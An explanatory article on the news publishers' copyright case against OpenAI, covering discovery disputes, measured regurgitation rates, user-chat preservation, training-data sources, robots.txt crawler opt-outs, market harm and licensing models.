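In August, OpenAI responded that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reported that the company described the disputed conduct as routine for a heavily litigated case. OpenAI had argued earlier that Project Giraffe was built to answer a different question from the publishers', though its lawyer acknowledged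 that the two were closely related. The sanctions motion was still pending when the parties sought summary judgment in September, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

Judge Wang has already sided with the publishers on some of the underlying disputes. On 9 March 2026 she found that Monaco had not been properly prepared for his first deposition and that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that both collections predate the output filter and that she postponed a decision on sanctions.

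So far, the older conversations do not seem to show that the filter was hiding a much larger problem. The parties' first expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations of news articles in 108 million conversations, a number of conversations that matches the 20 million sample plus the 88 million. That is about 630 per billion, roughly half the rate OpenAI's expert found in the sample alone. The comparison is rough, because the experts counted in different ways and OpenAI had called the older collections unrepresentative.

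The missing tenth of the sample is also unlikely to explain such a low rate. Even if the replaced conversations had contained regurgitation ten times as often as the others, the count would have risen only from 24 to about 46. The billions of conversations outside the sample are a bigger unknown, particularly if people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are more likely to delete their chats. The sample is least reliable on retrieval, because the 88 million older conversations contain no retrieved pages to check the sample against.

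### Independent measurements

Nearly all of these figures come from experts paid by a party to the lawsuit. OpenAI says the publishers withdrew one study in the autumn of 2026 after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it. Academic work provides a partial check on the figures.

*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) starts from the lawsuit and measures how readily different companies' models reproduce news articles. OpenAI's models did so less readily than those of Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. Memorisation was markedly higher in models with more than about 100 billion weights. The models tested are now old, as are those in the lawsuit.

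Later studies have focused on books. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely but had not memorised most others. An average across many works can therefore hide a few that the model can reproduce at length, and this may be true of the publishers' 4.4 per cent.

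In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial products with their safeguards in place. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4 per cent before refusing to continue. The settings differed for each model, so the numbers are not a strict ranking. A bestselling novel is also much easier to extract than a newspaper article from 1975.

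Both comparisons support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards have some effect, but they also suggest that its figures may not apply to other developers. If Judge Stein found fair use partly because OpenAI's models so rarely repeat articles, a company whose models repeat them far more often would have a weaker case for fair use.

### Keeping and disclosing users' chats

The dispute over evidence has affected users who have no part in the case. OpenAI normally keeps conversations in searchable form for about 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. On 13 May 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the request inappropriate and said it set a bad precedent. Judge Stein left the order in place in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users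 would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Both sides later agreed to end the duty in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The duty ended on 26 September 2025, allowing OpenAI to go back to deleting most chats. TechRound reported that the news plaintiffs could still access the logs OpenAI had already saved, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

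The argument then moved from keeping conversations to handing them over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. When OpenAI objected to producing even those in full, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called its concern for privacy "simply a pretext". OpenAI (2025) took its objection to Judge Stein, who upheld the order to produce them in early January 2026.

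Judge Wang had relied on three protections: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the lawyers could use the data. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) also reports that she thought conversations containing none of the publishers' text could still be relevant to fair use. That follows from OpenAI's argument, because a company that relies on how rarely its model copies has to let the other side examine the conversations in which the model copied nothing. Stein added that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, and that no case required a court to choose the least burdensome method.

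Other developers would do well to plan how they store user conversations before anyone sues. A company that deletes conversations quickly protects its users, but it may have to stop deleting them at short notice and may lose records that would support its defence. It could keep a random sample with personal details removed and document how it chose the sample, which would have avoided much of the argument over the 20 million conversations.

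A developer has to test its models for memorised text to build a filter like OpenAI's, but the results may later be used as evidence of what the models contain. The publishers have asked for any such tests that OpenAI ran after they sued. Judge Wang denied the request without prejudice, so they can ask again.

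## Taking news text: sources, opt-outs and payment

The news plaintiffs want Judge Stein to treat acquiring their articles as an infringement separate from training and retrieval. The outcome therefore depends partly on where OpenAI got the text and whether publishers could withhold it.

### Where the training text came from

OpenAI built the WebText dataset for GPT-2 and an expanded version, WebText2, for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, using Reddit users' upvotes on links as a rough test of a page's quality. *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (Kint, 2026) argues that this weakens OpenAI's claim that it gathered a broad range of text without targeting news. Kint, who runs the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, says OpenAI was seeking out exactly the kind of work copyright protects. But a quality filter would bring in plenty of journalism even if nobody at OpenAI had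 set out to collect it. Ziff Davis alleges that hundreds of its articles appear in full in a sample of WebText that OpenAI posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, under a licence that let anyone copy or sell them.

From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI also used a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. According to PPC Land, the publishers say they never authorised that archive, and that Common Crawl's terms require users to follow the terms of the sites it copies. The archive includes paywalled articles. Some news sites send the whole article to the browser and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers, but Common Crawl's scraper collects the text without running that code.

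According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI responds that Common Crawl has its own policy on robots.txt, and that OpenAI filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. OpenAI could have trained on paywalled articles without bypassing paywalls itself, because Common Crawl had already collected them. A blocklist of domains would miss copies of the articles on other websites.

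OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers. The corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the newspaper published between January 1987 and June 2007. Its written licence permitted only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. OpenAI denies that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on the corpus, which would have meant training the model further on those articles after pretraining. That denial does not rule out other uses, such as pretraining.

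Lawyers disagree about how much the source of a text matters. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup considered the pirated books separately from training. The Wikimedia Foundation contends that scraping a page is not, on its own, a "use" for copyright purposes, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). The law professor Matthew Sag takes a middle position in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), treating improper sourcing as part of the market-harm factor rather than as a separate use. If the judge prefers the publishers' approach, a developer could win on training and still owe damages for how it built the dataset.

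### robots.txt and the crawlers it names

A website's robots.txt is a plain text file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Two lines are enough to ask ChatGPT's browsing agent to stay away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

The file can't enforce the request, so a crawler complies only if its operator programs it to. A publisher can name individual crawlers in the file, and at least five are relevant to this dispute.

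| Crawler | Operator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Builds the public archive that developers train on |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Collects pages for training |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetches pages to answer a user's question |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Supports Browse, since 2024 |
| bingbot | Microsoft | Builds the Bing index that supplies links and snippets |

Separate crawlers let a publisher refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers, but blocking a crawler does not undo earlier copying. OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023, after it had trained GPT-3 and GPT-4, so blocking GPTBot could not have kept articles out of those models. A publisher could have blocked CCBot earlier, but only if it knew that AI developers were using Common Crawl.

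### Whether silence amounted to consent

OpenAI's consent argument concerns only Browse, its browsing agent. The company argues that it was entitled to infer permission for any copies the agent made before a publisher acted to block it. OpenAI announced Browse in March 2023, said the agent would obey robots.txt and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, on 1 April, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block the agent. In April 2024 it added a hard block, which makes the server refuse the agent's requests.

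OpenAI relies on *Field v. Google*, a 2006 decision in Nevada. The court found that an author had given Google an implied licence because he knew how to keep his pages out of its cache and chose not to. According to PayAuthors, the publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they had objected through their terms of use, bot blocking and lawsuits.

OpenAI has good evidence that the Times knew about the agent. The newspaper also blocked GPTBot in August 2023, which shows that it objected to training but also that it knew how to block one OpenAI crawler without blocking another. The implied-licence argument is much weaker for copies made after the Times sued on 27 December 2023, because OpenAI could hardly infer permission from then on. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), which OpenAI cites, a Pennsylvania court recognised that a lawsuit may revoke an implied licence.

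Another obstacle for OpenAI is *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, a 2013 decision from Judge Stein's court about a service that sent news excerpts to paying clients. The judge in that case refused to infer a licence from the absence of a robots.txt block. OpenAI says she wrongly assumed that robots.txt could only allow or forbid all crawling. It says its own crawlers have separate names so that publishers can allow some uses and block others.

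The comparison with search engines is also imperfect, because websites tolerated Google's copying partly in return for readers. The publishers cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing that Google scraped two pages for every visitor it sent to a site in 2015. By June 2025, Google scraped 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI scraped 1,500. OpenAI's figure appears to include crawling for training, so it probably overstates the imbalance for Browse alone.

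OpenAI says that for more than 96 per cent of the alleged Browse copies, it received only a short snippet from Bing and never requested the page from the publisher. That helps its fair use defence, since the Second Circuit approved Google's snippets. But it also makes it hard to treat a publisher's failure to block ChatGPT-User in robots.txt as consent to those copies, because a block applies to visits to the publisher's site and would not, by itself, have stopped Bing from supplying a snippet.

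### The Ziff Davis ruling

Ziff Davis says it used robots.txt to tell GPTBot not to crawl its sites, and that OpenAI ignored the instruction. Ziff Davis sued under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works.

On 15 December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed that claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which is a request and does not control access to the lawn. He added that even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires something closer to decrypting a work or hacking into a computer.

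Ignoring robots.txt is still risky after the ruling. Ziff Davis's copyright claim over training continues, and a plaintiff could cite a developer's disregard for an explicit refusal as evidence that the infringement was wilful. The ruling also leaves the consent argument open, because robots.txt can tell crawlers what a publisher wants even if it does not block them.

Bypassing a login or a working paywall would be riskier, because those are more likely to count as access controls. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that newly unsealed records raise questions about paywalled material, and that one consultant thought proof of deliberate circumvention would be a more serious problem for OpenAI.

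### How publishers control access now

By the end of 2023, 48 per cent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research that OpenAI cites. In a later survey of 100 leading British and American news sites, the marketing software company BuzzStream found that 79 per cent blocked at least one AI training crawler and 71 per cent at least one retrieval crawler. The surveys covered different sites and crawlers, so the difference between their results does not precisely measure how much blocking increased.

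Some publishers now offer AI crawlers terms instead of refusing them access. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025, lets a website point crawlers to machine-readable terms, which can include a fee for each crawl or for each answer that uses the site's content. Like robots.txt, it relies on developers to comply. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service, introduced in July 2025, can withhold a page until the crawler's operator agrees to pay. The server sends the crawler a "payment required" response with the price.

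Paid crawling works only if crawlers identify themselves honestly, and it does not cover copies of an article elsewhere on the web. A developer that wants to show it respected a site's terms should save the robots.txt file and any licence terms with each page, since both can change after the crawl.

### Whether ChatGPT replaces news sites

Some of the publishers' best evidence of market harm comes from the defendants. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in testimony that chatbots can provide information without a visit to the source. Microsoft also recorded lower click-through rates to the publishers' sites from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches, although the figures are blacked out in the public brief.

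Turley's message is awkward for OpenAI, but a product can replace a newspaper commercially without causing the kind of harm that copyright law recognizes. Under *Google Books*, a visit lost because ChatGPT supplied a fact would generally not count as such harm. It would count if ChatGPT supplied enough of the reporter's wording to substitute for the article.

OpenAI's main evidence is a study by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He used data on individual users to test whether adopting ChatGPT changed how often people visited the publishers' websites, and found no effect. He had too little individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he examined their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but offered no empirical analysis of their own. The lack of such analysis is a gap in the publishers' case,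 although the defendants have the burden of proving fair use.

OpenAI also points to the Times's finances. The newspaper passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its digital advertising revenue rose 20.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are weaker evidence than Goldfarb's study, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5 per cent in 2025, but in August 2026 the company wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising fell.

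There is evidence that other AI products reduce traffic. PPC Land cites a randomised study in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 per cent. The effect may be smaller for ChatGPT, because many of its users would not have clicked on a news link anyway.

The age of the articles helps OpenAI defend its use of them in pretraining. More than 95 per cent of the Times works in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981. Few readers would cancel a subscription because a model had learned from a 1975 article. The argument doesn't help much with retrieval, which OpenAI built to find current information.

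To support their market dilution argument, the publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. The publishers also say Prism News runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. These figures show that competing text is cheap to produce, but they don't measure how many readers or advertisers have switched to it.

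### Whether lost licence fees count

The publishers say they are losing licence fees as well as readers. David Buttle, who founded the publisher licensing coalition Spur, argues the defendants' own conduct shows that news "has a market price". Microsoft and OpenAI priced and exchanged content between themselves, according to Abu-Fadel, and large AI companies have signed licences with publishers.

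This argument risks being circular, because a publisher is owed a fee only if the developer needed permission. The Second Circuit addressed the problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where an oil company had photocopied journal articles for its researchers. The court counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and ruled against Texaco partly because a clearing house already sold licences. Judge Stein must follow that decision, and each new AI licence gives the publishers more evidence that such a market exists.

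Sag argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, that a licence bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit does not prove a wider market exists, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. His points are more persuasive for pretraining than for retrieval, because a retrieval service can limit itself to sites it has agreements with and needs the current articles that publishers already sell.

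The US government opposes compulsory payment for training. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, and that the money would disproportionately benefit old media companies with large archives. It also rejects market dilution, the theory that AI training harms copyright holders by producing a flood of competing works. It argues that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him money whenever she published.

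The concern about smaller developers is reasonable, but it depends on how the fees work. A large fixed fee would hurt a start-up much more than a share of its revenue would. The government limits its argument to training and takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. It accepts that publishers can sell access to live or paywalled material whatever the court decides about training. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that the publishers asked Judge Stein to give the government's statement no weight, saying that it ignored the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office's views.

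Wikimedia objects only to retrieval, and wants developers who fetch a site's pages to follow its licence. For Wikipedia, that means crediting the source and keeping the material under the same open licence. A news publisher could ask for payment instead.

The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, opposes the unlicensed use of news text for both training and retrieval in a brief that the investigative newsroom ProPublica joined (Editor and Publisher, *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI*). Local news groups argue that unpaid use threatens community journalism (Rebuild Local News, *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief*, 2026). The economist Joseph Stiglitz also joined a brief for the plaintiffs, Hendrix reports.

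### Ways to pay

Most payments so far have come through private deals. In May 2025 the Times agreed to let Amazon use its articles in products such as Alexa and to train Amazon's models. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of what the Times spends on journalism, or $40 to $50 for each work it produces in a year. OpenAI also has licences, including one with Axios that focuses mostly on expanding local coverage, as Axios discloses in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

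A private deal can include things that fair use does not provide, such as a reliable feed of new articles or access behind a paywall. Developers would still have reasons to buy licences if OpenAI won on the training claims, though they would probably pay less for old articles. Private deals work less well for small publishers, whose articles may be worth less to a developer than the cost of negotiating.

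Collective licensing reduces that cost by letting one organisation license the work of many publishers and divide the money among them. It covers only publishers that join, and competitors who agree on a joint price may face antitrust claims. The Trump administration has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing systems but has not said when developers should need a licence.

Under a statutory scheme, the law would give developers permission and provide a way to set the fee. US law already does this for musicians who record a song that someone else has released. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a similar system for AI, with royalties paid to a central body. Abu-Fadel notes a push for statutory licensing in Europe and Brazil. Such a scheme could cover far more of the web than private deals, but publishers would lose the right to refuse. Only Congress could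 create one in the United States.

Any shared fund would also need a formula for dividing the money. Suppose a developer paid $100 million a year for a model trained on 13 trillion tokens, and the fund divided the money by the amount of text each publisher contributed. All the asserted works come to 10.8 billion tokens by the earlier estimate, so the five news plaintiffs would receive about $83,000 a year between them. Amazon reportedly pays the Times alone at least 240 times as much. News publishers would have good reason to demand payment based on quality, or on how often answers draw on their articles.
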